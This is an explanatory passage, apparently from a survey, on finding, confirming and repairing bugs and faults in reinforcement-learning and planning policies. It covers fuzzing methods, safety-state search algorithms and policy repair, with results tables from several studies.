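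A challenger's failure to beat a policy is better evidence that the policy is sound if the challenger can beat versions with known faults. A tester could check this by planting faults in copies of the policy, as Li and colleagues did to evaluate their metamorphic relations, and counting how many of those copies the challenger beats. If it beats few of them, its failure to beat the original is very weak evidence. If it beats most of them, the original probably doesn't have faults of that kind, though it may have others that the tester didn't think to plant.

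## How are situations worth testing found?

A test oracle checks one state at a time, so a tester also needs a supply of states in which the policy might do badly. The simplest source is uniform random sampling, which works well when the policy is poor. In Kang and colleagues' comparison of fuzzers, random testing completed 2,377 runs in the CARLA driving simulator in 12 hours. Their driving policy failed in 7.2% of random tests, or roughly once every four minutes.

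Finding a failure this way takes much longer when the policy is better. If a policy failed once in 10,000 tests, finding a failure at the same speed would take about 50 hours on average, and a 12-hour session would have a 79% chance of finding none. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) sampled starting states for another CARLA policy for two hours and saw one crash.

Failures are often concentrated in parts of the state space. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) ran a LunarLander policy from four million evenly spaced starting conditions. The policy failed in about 0.5% of them, and the failures were much denser in some regions than in others. After finding one failure, a tester can therefore search nearby for more, although many of those may be the same failure again.

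### Random walks through a planning task

In a planning task, giving every variable a random value can produce nonsense, such as two blocks that each sit on top of the other. Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this by reaching every test state through legal actions. Their fuzzer works as follows:

1. Put the task's initial state in the test pool.
2. Pick a random state from the pool and a random walk length from 1 to 5.
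3. At each step of the walk, discard any action that leads to a state from which a quick check proves the goal unreachable. Take one of the remaining actions at random.
4. Add the state at the end of the walk to the pool and return to step 2.

Each walk has at most five actions, but later walks start where earlier ones ended, so the pool gradually spreads away from the initial state.

To steer the walks towards bugs, Steinmetz and colleagues run the policy from every possible next state and favour the states with long runs. If the runs from three next states take 10, 20 and 70 steps, the fuzzer picks those states with probabilities 10%, 20% and 70%. If the policy fails from a next state, the fuzzer offers that state to the pool but doesn't walk through it, because its neighbours probably have the same problem.

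The table shows the percentage of test states confirmed as bugs with and without this bias. The goal-reaching figures are percentages of the whole pool, and the plan-cost figures are percentages of the states from which the policy reached the goal.

| Domain | Goal-reaching: no bias | Goal-reaching: bias | Plan cost: no bias | Plan cost: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 56.5 |
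| Satellite | 16.9 | 85.7 | 38.3 | 74.9 |
| Transport | 17.7 | 50.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Storage | 21.0 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 23.4 |
| VisitAll | 79.9 | 86.9 | 28.8 | 23.1 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5.9 | 1.1 | 53.5 | 60.0 |

The extra policy runs take time. On the tasks that Steinmetz and colleagues followed for 48 hours, the biased fuzzer took longer to find its first bugs but tended to find more in the end.

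A novelty filter admits a state to the pool only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that no state in the pool contains. For the delivery van, "at the depot with A's parcel delivered" would count as new if the van had both parcels on board in every pool state that placed it at the depot. In tests, the filter hardly changed the share of bugs, but it spread them across more separate regions. For goal-reaching, the average number of bug regions per task rose from 4.4 to 7.6 in Blocksworld and from 1.1 to 7.1 in Storage.

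### Biases based on the shape of a run

A run may be long simply because the goal is far away. In 2024, Eisenhut and colleagues therefore introduced three biases that look for signs of waste. Let $c(s_i,s_j)$ be the policy's cost between two states on its run, with $s_i$ before $s_j$. Let $h(s,t)$ be the estimated lowest cost from $s$ to $t$, and $h(s)$ the estimated lowest cost from $s$ to the goal. Each bias takes the largest value over all such pairs:

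- Detour: $c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_i,s_j)$, the policy's cost minus the cost of a direct route.
- Loopiness: $c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_j,s_i)$, which is high if the policy spends a lot and ends up close to where it was.
- Surface: $c(s_i,s_j) - [h(s_i) - h(s_j)]$, the policy's cost minus its progress towards the goal.

Suppose the van drives from the depot to A, back to the depot and then to B, a total of 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 units. It drives 10 units between A and B, but the direct road is 5 units, so the detour score is 5. The surface score is also 5, because returning to the depot takes 3 units and leaves the van 2 units further from finishing.

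With exact distances, a positive detour or surface score proves that a solvable state is a bug. But computing exact distances requires solving planning problems, so Eisenhut and colleagues use a fast estimate that ignores the harmful side effects of actions. With this estimate, a high score only marks a state as worth testing, and the oracle still has to confirm the bug. The table shows the percentage of test states that their combined oracle confirmed as bugs, for six of the 18 combinations of policy type and domain.

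| Policy and domain | No bias | Run cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNet, Beluga (unloading aircraft parts) | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| ASNet, Woodworking | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| ASNet, Satellite | 67.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 85.9 |
| ASNet, Floortile | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Graph network, Delivery | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
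| Graph network, VisitAll | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

At least one new bias beat both older options in 12 of the 18 combinations, though often only slightly. Most of the improvement over unbiased walks came from running the policy at all. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would help much, because even the versions that used exact distances were generally not much better on the tasks small enough to compute those distances.

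In Floortile, fuzzing with any of the biases worked worse than fuzzing without one. When the 2024 fuzzer finds a state from which the policy fails, it always steps to that state, and in Floortile most failures happen in states where the goal is already out of reach. The biased walks probably filled the pool with such states, where failing isn't a bug.

### Searching a simulator

In a simulator, a test usually begins with a list of numbers that sets the starting situation, such as the positions of other cars. A fuzzer changes some of the numbers in an earlier list, runs the policy and decides whether to keep the new list for further changes. The main methods differ in how they make that decision.

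MDPFuzz, the tool of Pang and colleagues, uses reward and unfamiliarity. It prefers to modify starting states where a small nudge changes the policy's total reward a lot. If the modified state leads to a crash, the tool reports it. Otherwise it keeps the state if the run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if the sequence of states looks unlike earlier sequences. To measure the latter, it estimates the density

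$$p(s_0)\prod_{t}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)},$$

where a low value means an unfamiliar run. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, the tool needs just two statistical models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Comparing a run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took 54 seconds, while the density took a quarter of a second.

Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious errors in the original code. In one task, the pool stored references to starting states instead of copies, so it filled with the final states of runs. They rewrote the tool and compared it with a version without the density model. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in CARLA. Outside CARLA, the full tool spent more time computing densities than running tests. Both versions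 beat random testing in every task except LunarLander, where all three methods performed equally, even though the failures there are clustered.

According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), CureFuzz replaces the density with a measure of novelty that uses two neural networks. One network learns to predict the other's output, so its error is small for familiar situations and large for new ones. SeqDivFuzz compares each run in progress with earlier runs and stops it if it looks too similar, which leaves more time for other tests. Kang and colleagues' G-Model trains a generator on normal test situations, then rewards it for producing unusual final states.

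Quality-diversity search looks for many kinds of failure at once. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites, which sorts runs into a grid by how the policy behaved. For LunarLander, one axis was the lander's horizontal position when it first touched the ground and the other was its vertical speed. Each cell keeps only the starting state whose run earned the lowest reward, and the algorithm creates new tests by modifying these states. It therefore keeps a crash at an unusual position even if there are worse crashes in other cells.

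With 5,000 tests per method, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing in LunarLander, 30% more in BipedalWalker and 12% more in Taxi, a grid game about driving passengers. Novelty Search, which searches only for new behaviour and does not use reward, found 56% more than random testing in BipedalWalker but 23% fewer in Taxi.

Reward is a poor guide to finding failures when a policy is good. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful Cart Pole run earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use reward to distinguish a near-failure from an easy success. In their approach, the tester specifies which values make the task hardest, such as a high starting speed, and the method tests those first. It also spreads tests evenly over the remaining space, because policies that succeed on hard tasks sometimes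 fail on easy ones. Compared with random testing, it more than halved the effort needed to find a first failure. However, it depends on the tester's judgement, and the hardest settings are also the most likely to be impossible.

### Learning to predict failures

If tests are slow to run, a tester can train a model to predict which will fail and run only those most likely to. Uesato and colleagues trained such a model on failures from early in the policy's training. STARLA instead searches recorded runs with a genetic algorithm. As Mazouni and colleagues describe it, the algorithm treats each run as an individual and its state-action pairs as genes, and recombines the runs into new ones that end in failure. The search doesn't have to execute the policy, but the tester must check afterwards that the policy would have taken the actions in the new runs.

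Indago uses the log of the policy's training to train a classifier that predicts from a starting situation whether the run will fail. It then searches for situations with a high predicted chance of failure, usually beginning from failures in the log. Indago-Nexus adds search objectives that favor finding different kinds of failure.

These classifiers ignore everything between the start of a run and its result. In October 2026, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, presented a tool that also uses the steps in between. DreamTest trains a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop and what the policy will do next. Given a new starting situation $c$, it imagines $K$ complete runs and computes a failure score:

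$$s(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t q_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}.$$

Here $q_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined run $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of ending at step 10, where the predicted probability of failure is 0.9, and a 70% chance of ending at step 20, where it is 0.1. The run then contributes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

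Xu and colleagues let each method propose 50 tests and counted the failures that weren't already in the training log. The best DreamTest version found an average of 14.5 in a parking task, 21.5 with a simulated humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, a driving task. The best versions using other predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing and MDPFuzz each averaged fewer than one in both vehicle tasks.

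Imagining the run mattered most in DonkeyCar. Without it, the score for ranking failures above successes (the area under the precision–recall curve) fell from 0.393 to 0.177. For the humanoid, the score barely changed, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

A limit of 50 tests favours methods that do more computation to choose each test. DreamTest needs 20 minutes to an hour to train one world model, and its best results used ten models. MDPFuzz normally uses that time to run tests. DreamTest's advantage is therefore clearest when each test takes a lot of time or money, as with a physical robot.

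### Five fuzzers against random testing

The July 2026 comparison by Kang and colleagues limited testing by time instead. They ran MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, a quality-diversity fuzzer (QDFuzz) and random testing for 12 hours each on the same policies, and repeated every experiment five times. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication results. The tested policies' failure rates in random tests ranged from 1.1% in MountainCar to 7.2% in CARLA. They counted a crash only if the validation policies avoided it.

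| Method | MountainCar: tests | MountainCar: crashes | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
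| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |
| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but its lead over random testing in MountainCar was only 2%. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments because it spends no time choosing what to test. In CARLA, simulation takes most of the time, so all methods ran a similar number of tests and choosing them well mattered more. MDPFuzz crashed the car in 15.2% of its CARLA tests, compared with 6.6% for random testing, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than half the average.

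The ranking changes if the number of tests is limited. In BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests produced a crash, compared with 3.3% of MDPFuzz's. MDPFuzz found more crashes overall because it ran nearly three times as many tests. Kang and colleagues also counted how many rounds of changes each crash required. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one round per crash on average, while G-Model needed nearly 1,000.

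CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard so many starting states that they ran out within four hours in MountainCar and eight hours in BipedalWalker. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five repeats, which matches the number of starting states Kang and colleagues had supplied. Its crash total may therefore reflect the number of starting states more than the quality of the policy.

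The original MDPFuzz evaluation did not include a comparison with random testing, and Kang and colleagues note that this omission is common. Without that comparison, a fuzzer that finds 1,000 crashes looks impressive even if random sampling would have found 8,000 in the same time.

### Many crashes or one crash many times

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the run differs. If a car hits the same obstacle from two positions a centimetre apart, they count two crashes. They argue that the causes may differ, since the car might misjudge the obstacle in one case and react too slowly in the other. That is possible, but the rule counts both crashes even when the cause is the same, so a fuzzer can raise its count by making tiny changes to a crash it has already found.

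They therefore also grouped the crashes into clusters, once by starting situation (input diversity) and once by what happened during the run (output diversity). The table gives the average number of clusters in the two harder environments.

| Method | BipedalWalker: input | BipedalWalker: output | CARLA: input | CARLA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
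| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, but they formed only two behavioural clusters, fewer than for any other method. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz started from the most varied situations, but the robot fell in only two ways, compared with nearly 16 under random testing. Kang and colleagues recommend SeqDivFuzz for finding varied crashes. Its output diversity supports this recommendation in CARLA but not in BipedalWalker.

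The cluster counts are rough. So many are exactly 2.0 that two is probably the minimum the procedure can return, and the number of clusters depends on a threshold the researchers choose. Xu and colleagues avoid relying on one choice by repeating their comparison for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. When DreamTest ranked a pool of random candidates, it covered the most clusters at almost every setting in the parking and humanoid tasks, but only at the higher settings in DonkeyCar.

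Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same failures. In LunarLander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more grid cells with failures than random testing, but the final states of those failures were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. An engineer could reasonably count this as one problem if the slide caused the failures, or as several if the touchdowns did.

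### Using the crashes for repair and monitoring

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the crashes were useful for retraining. They retrained the BipedalWalker policy on a mixture of crash data and ordinary training data, then ran each fuzzer again for 12 hours. QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes in the policy retrained on its own discoveries, down from 2,418 to 1,414. The reduction was 19.5% for MDPFuzz, 14.1% for G-Model, 11.8% for SeqDivFuzz, 8.1% for random testing and zero for CureFuzz.

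A policy can learn to pass one fuzzer's tests without becoming safer in general. After training on QDFuzz's crashes, the policy crashed 30.7% more often under MDPFuzz and 15.1% more often under random testing. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by all six methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, which is some evidence that the variety of crashes matters more than the quantity.

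On a fixed set of 1,000 random tests, the failure rate started at 1.6% and ended between 1.3% and 2.6%. Most of these changes amount to a few tests out of 1,000, so they may be due to chance. The repaired policies also failed between 0.9% and 2.0% of the tests because of new errors.

Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to monitor runs and recognise those about to end in a crash. It was between 93% and 100% accurate, even on crashes found by a different fuzzer, and it raised false alarms in at most 5.2% of normal runs. But the task was fairly easy, since always predicting "no crash" would have been right 70% of the time. The crash examples were also the last 25 steps before a fall, when the robot may already have been toppling, and a useful monitor has to warn while the policy can still recover.

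### Old failures counted as new

Outdated results can also mislead methods that learn from training logs, because the finished policy may do better than it did when the log was recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking situations with the finished policy, only 2.0% of the results changed. But the logged failures were rare, and 71 of them, about 60%, became successes. Scoring a predictor against the logged results would count predictions of those 71 failures as correct, even though the finished policy no longer fails in those situations.

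In the other two tasks, 7.9% and 10.0% of the results changed, with similar numbers in each direction. In DonkeyCar, more successes became failures than the reverse. Improvement during training can't explain that, so some of these runs probably depend on chance.

A search that starts from logged failures may return those same failures. In DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 tests, but 33.0 of them exactly matched failures in the log, leaving 3.8 new ones. When DreamTest ranked fresh random situations instead, it found 12.2 new failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate predictor kept the search close to known crashes. The count of new failures excludes only situations that match a logged failure to four decimal places, so a slightly shifted copy still counts as new.

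### Whether the situation could occur

The random walks of Steinmetz and colleagues guarantee that a state is reachable, but not that it will occur in practice, because the fuzzer may take actions that neither the policy nor any sensible operator would choose. A fault in such a state still meets the definition of a bug, though an engineer may prefer to fix others first.

Changing a simulator's state can create a situation that is unrealistic or impossible to handle. Pang and colleagues change only the start of a run, because a car that suddenly appeared halfway through would break the continuity of the scene. They also keep the changes within limits meant to ensure that a perfect policy could succeed. In BipedalWalker, for example, the obstacles are far enough apart for a good walker to pass each one.

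Retraining a policy on highly unusual tests can make it fail more often. After Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes that CureFuzz found, random testing found 47.8% more crashes. They attribute the increase to abnormal situations that pulled the policy away from ordinary ones. By contrast, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that repair reduced failures by 73%, but it measured this with CureFuzz itself.

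A realistic crash may still have been unavoidable. Rewards are low in situations that no policy could survive, so a fuzzer that searches for low rewards may find more of these situations as its search improves. DreamTest's failure score can also be high for a parking layout that leaves no way into the space. Xu and colleagues confirm failures by running only the tested policy, so a test oracle is still needed to identify the avoidable ones.

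## Which decision in a bad run was the mistake, and can it be repaired?

After an oracle confirms a bug, the developer still has to find which decision to change, because a car that accelerates into a wall may have driven well in many of the earlier bug states. Jain and colleagues therefore extended policy testing with a search for the decision that caused the failure.

### From bugs to faults

In their terms, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there however chance events turn out, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is a decision by the policy under test that can lead directly from a safe state to an unsafe one.

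In one of their benchmarks, a truck drives along a straight line of locations and must not pass the end. Suppose the truck can change its speed by at most 1 at each step and then moves as many units as its new speed. From speed 4, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units to stop. The policy accelerates until the end is at most 5 units away and then brakes.

| Step | Distance to the end | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision | Is the state a bug? |
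|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 0 | Accelerate | Yes |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | Accelerate | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Accelerate | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Brake | No |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Brake | No |

The truck passes the end in step 5. The first three states are bugs because the truck could still have stopped from them. By step 4 it could no longer stop, so the last two states are not bugs, although they are closest to the failure. The fault is the decision to accelerate in step 3.

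Nothing depends on chance here, so the truck can't return to a safe state once it has entered an unsafe one, and the run has only one fault. If chance plays a part, a run can contain several faults. A policy may take an unnecessary risk without crashing and take another one later. Both decisions are faults, even if only the second leads to a crash.

Like the worst-case definition of a bug, this definition of a fault can't be met on a road where no driver can rule out a collision. A decision could instead count as a fault if it makes it impossible to keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit, but nobody has yet built the fault analysis for that definition.

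### Finding the fault

Jain and colleagues first need a run that fails. Their fuzzer picks a random starting state, then lets the policy choose every action while it chooses the chance outcomes. It estimates how far each possible outcome is from the failure condition, for example by how many units the truck has left, and continues from the closest one. If several outcomes are equally close, it looks further ahead. In 1,000 attempts per benchmark, this found many more failing runs than choosing outcomes at random. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took by far the longest.

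The next step is to decide which states on the failing run are safe. This is easier than ordinary planning because a safe policy doesn't have to reach the goal. A truck that stays put is safe forever, so the search can end as soon as it finds a loop that avoids failure.

The search algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries the actions in a state one at a time and examines every possible outcome of each. If one outcome is unsafe, the algorithm moves on to the next action. If an outcome leads back to a state it is still examining, it accepts that outcome provisionally. TarjanSafe uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach each other, to recognise when it has examined a whole loop, and only then records a state as safe.

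The tool applies this search to the states of the failing run in reverse order, reusing earlier results. For the truck, it would find the states in steps 5 and 4 unsafe and the state in step 3 safe, so it would report the decision in step 3. It then continues to the start of the run to look for other faults.

Jain and colleagues tried the method on small neural network policies in 13 benchmarks, including block stacking (Blocksworld), sliding puzzles, trucks on a line and control tasks such as Cart Pole. The fuzzer found no failing runs in Blocksworld. In the other benchmarks, TarjanSafe took a fraction of a second to decide whether a state was safe in almost every case. It found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and nearly always exactly one. The remaining runs may have started in unsafe states, or the search may have run out of time or memory.

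Proving a fault takes more work than proving a bug, because the search must also show that one of the outcomes is unsafe, which requires ruling out every policy from that point. On the hardest of these proofs, LRTDP, a general algorithm for decisions under uncertainty, did slightly better than TarjanSafe.

TarjanSafe can also be very slow when a state is safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs a task in which the only loop runs through the starting state, so TarjanSafe can't confirm any state as safe until it has followed every path. With 20 layers, the task has 42 states but more than a million paths.

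Their replacement, iPI, starts with one policy, looks for unsafe states that the policy can reach, changes the decisions that lead to them, and repeats. Each unsuccessful round identifies at least one more unsafe state, so there can't be more rounds than states. On the older benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe. On a version of the game Flappy Bird in which a bird flies round the same obstacles forever, its advantage on safe states grew exponentially.

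### How many decisions would have to change?

A safe alternative policy may have little in common with the tested one. Jain and colleagues therefore also search only among policies that differ from it at most $r$ times. They measure the distance between the tested policy $\pi$ and an alternative $\pi'$ from state $s$ as

$$\delta_s(\pi,\pi')=\max_{\text{runs of }\pi'\text{ from }s}\;(\text{number of steps at which }\pi'\text{ departs from }\pi).$$

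A state is an $r$-bug if the tested policy is unsafe there but some policy with $\delta_s(\pi,\pi') \le r$ is safe.

The truck's first state is a 1-bug. If the truck keeps its speed in step 3 instead of accelerating, it reaches a point 5 units from the end at speed 3. The policy then brakes as usual and stops in time. The developer can conclude that the policy handles the rest of the approach correctly and that its only mistake is braking too late. If the policy never braked, one change wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to look for a more general problem.

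Jain and colleagues describe a repair with $r = 1$ as changing a single decision, but this is exact only if nothing depends on chance. The formula counts changes along one run at a time. If a gust of wind can push a vehicle left or right, a repair with $r = 1$ may change one decision after a gust from the left and another after a gust from the right. Counting the changed decisions across all possible runs would avoid this, but it took too much computation.

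The formula also counts a repeated change every time it occurs. If a truck drives endlessly round a circuit and has to brake earlier at the same bend on every lap, the number of changes is infinite, so the bug is not an $r$-bug for any finite $r$.

For the same reason, limiting $r$ didn't make bugs faster to confirm. The unrestricted search could often finish quickly by finding a safe loop, but the restricted search can't use a loop that contains a change, and it confirmed far fewer bugs. The restriction does help confirm faults, because there are fewer alternatives to rule out. But these results are weaker, since a state with no safe policy within one change may have a safe policy that makes two.

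### Repairing the faulty decisions

*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, describes a tool that uses the faults to repair the policy and then searches for more faults. Each policy is a set of about 20 decision trees. In each state, every tree leads to one leaf, which holds a score for each action. The policy adds up each action's scores across the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

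To repair a policy, the tool changes the leaf scores $\nu$ as little as possible, so that a different action wins in every faulty state:

$$\min_{\nu'}\lVert \nu'-\nu\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T'(s_i,a_i)<\max_{a\neq a_i}T'(s_i,a)\ \text{ for every fault }(s_i,a_i),$$

where $T'(s,a)$ is the new total for action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose "accelerate" has a total of 1.1 and "keep speed" has 1.0. Lowering one leaf's score for "accelerate" by slightly more than 0.1 changes the decision. Other states that lead to the same leaf get the lower score too, so the repair can also correct similar faults that the tests didn't find.

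The constraint requires a different action but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. If the new action is also a fault, the tool has to find it in the next round. The tool keeps all earlier constraints, so a repaired fault can't return.

Cascioli and colleagues used one set of 10,000 starting states to find faults and a separate 10,000 to evaluate the repaired policy. For comparison, they added trees that penalise the faulty action only in the exact states where the tests found it. For six of their benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of starting states from which the policy can fail and the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

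| Benchmark | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: exact states only | Unsafe: full repair | Goal: before | Goal: full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Car | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 77.6 | 100 |
| One-way truck, large | 100 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| One-way truck, large, icy with parking | 99.9 | 99.7 | 21.1 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Two-way truck, large | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two-way truck, small, icy | 100 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
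| Blocksworld (one of two versions) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 37.3 |

On the large one-way line, correcting 11,349 faults only in the exact states where they occurred still left 95.3% of the starting states unsafe, so nearly all the benefit came from the effect on other states. In six of the benchmarks, a separate program proved that the final policy was completely safe.

After the repair, the large two-way truck almost never fails, but it doesn't reach the goal either. In Blocksworld, the repairs made the policy go in circles, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell by more than half. Cascioli and colleagues call Blocksworld the only exception to their finding that the repairs improved safety without making the policy reach the goal less often, but the small icy truck also reached the goal less often after its repair.

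Such repairs are harder in ordinary neural networks, where changing a single weight can affect decisions everywhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of network that divides the states into cells and takes the same action throughout each cell. If a verifier finds a possible failure, the repair tool looks for a safe action one step earlier. If none exists, it goes back another step and looks for a safe sequence one step longer. It then adds a correction to the affected cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

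In a cruise-control task, these repairs changed 8.2% of the controllers' behaviour on average, while fine-tuning the same controllers until they passed verification changed 96.9%. In another comparison, ordinary networks were trained for 200,000 more steps with a method that, unlike the fine-tuning, used no information about which states lead to unavoidable crashes. None of the networks was free of failures afterwards, and some collected much less reward.

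In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) show how to retrain an ordinary network when there is only a simulator. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, their tool searches for a way through the level and backs up whenever Mario loses a life. The points where it has to choose again are dangerous, so it tests the policy there. If the policy fails, the tool retrains it on examples of safe play from nearby. This corrected most of the unsafe behaviour they found, whereas more training without the examples did not make the policy safer.

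### Training from bug states

A developer can also use bugs to train a policy without locating the faulty decisions. If training runs start from a bug state, the learning algorithm may find which later decisions to change. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, tried this in six two-dimensional games and driving tasks.

Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one state is a relaxation, or an easier version, of the other. They tested the policy on all the pairs at 50 regular intervals during training. If the policy collected less reward from the easier state than from the harder one in all of several repeated runs, they added the easier state to a list of bugs. A state that failed several tests appeared on the list several times, so training was more likely to start from it.

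Too many starts from bug states could make the policy forget how to handle normal ones. Eniser and colleagues therefore set the probability of starting from a bug to

$$p=\alpha(1-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in reward from one training run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. They used $\alpha = 0.5$ in five tasks and 0.35 in the sixth. If rewards change by 20% on average, for example, $p$ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If training becomes less stable, $p$ falls.

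They trained five policies with this method and five without it for each task, and compared bug counts among versions with similar rewards.

| Task | State pairs | Bugs compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1,000 | Fewer at all reward levels |
| Highway | 1,000 | Clearly fewer |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 500 | Slightly fewer at all reward levels |
| Go To Object | 500 | Fewer at the two highest reward levels, mixed below |
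| Intersection | 500 | Fewer at some reward levels, more at rewards of 5 to 5.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 1,000 | Fewer at rewards of 230 to 250, similar elsewhere |

The method also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often, although it always produced some. Comparing only policies with similar rewards hides this drawback. Eniser and colleagues suggest that in BipedalWalker, training alternated between learning the bug states and forgetting the normal ones. They used the lower value of $\alpha$ in Go To Object because it had few bugs and the policy could easily overfit to them.

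The bug counts come from the same state pairs that supplied the extra starting states, so a policy could have learned to handle those states without improving on similar ones. The experiment shows that training can remove known bugs, but not how many bugs the policies have in other states.

### Choosing a policy by its bugs

Bug tests can also help choose among saved versions of a policy, as they did in the Miconic elevator domain. Eisenhut and colleagues trained four ASNets per planning domain for 60 rounds each and saved the policy after every round, which gave them 240 policies to choose from in each domain. They scored each policy on 40 validation tasks. A third of the score depended on how many tasks the policy solved, a third on how many other states it solved, and a third on how few bugs an oracle found. The last two parts mattered mostly for choosing between policies that solved about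 the same number of tasks. Choosing by the number of bugs alone worked less well in preliminary experiments.

They then evaluated the chosen policies on new tasks. The table compares the policy chosen by the original training procedure with those chosen using validation tasks. Results are averaged over four repetitions.

| Domain (test tasks) | Solved: original choice | Solved: most validation tasks | Solved: with bug tests | Bugs (%): most validation tasks | Bugs (%): with bug tests |
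|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic (70) | 48.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 47.5 |
| Transport (55) | 37.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 30.3 | 21.4 |
| Satellite (60) | 53.3 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Rovers (39) | 8.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Blocksworld (60) | 39.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Spanner (84) | 6.0 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 43.8 |

Most of the increase in solved tasks came from using validation tasks at all. Adding bug tests further improved the choice of policy in Miconic, Transport and Satellite, but made no real difference in Rovers and Blocksworld. In Spanner, the policy chosen with bug tests had fewer bugs but solved about nine fewer tasks.

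Eisenhut and colleagues also used the score during training, to decide which saved policy to train further. With 40 training rounds in total, this raised the number of solved tasks from 29.5 to 36.8 in Childsnack and from 16.3 to 20.5 in Floortile, but reduced it from 74.3 to 67.0 in Spanner. With 240 rounds, it rarely helped, and in Floortile the number fell from 23.0 to 18.8. One likely reason is that repeated selection favours policies that happen to suit the validation tasks.

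### Testing again with new states

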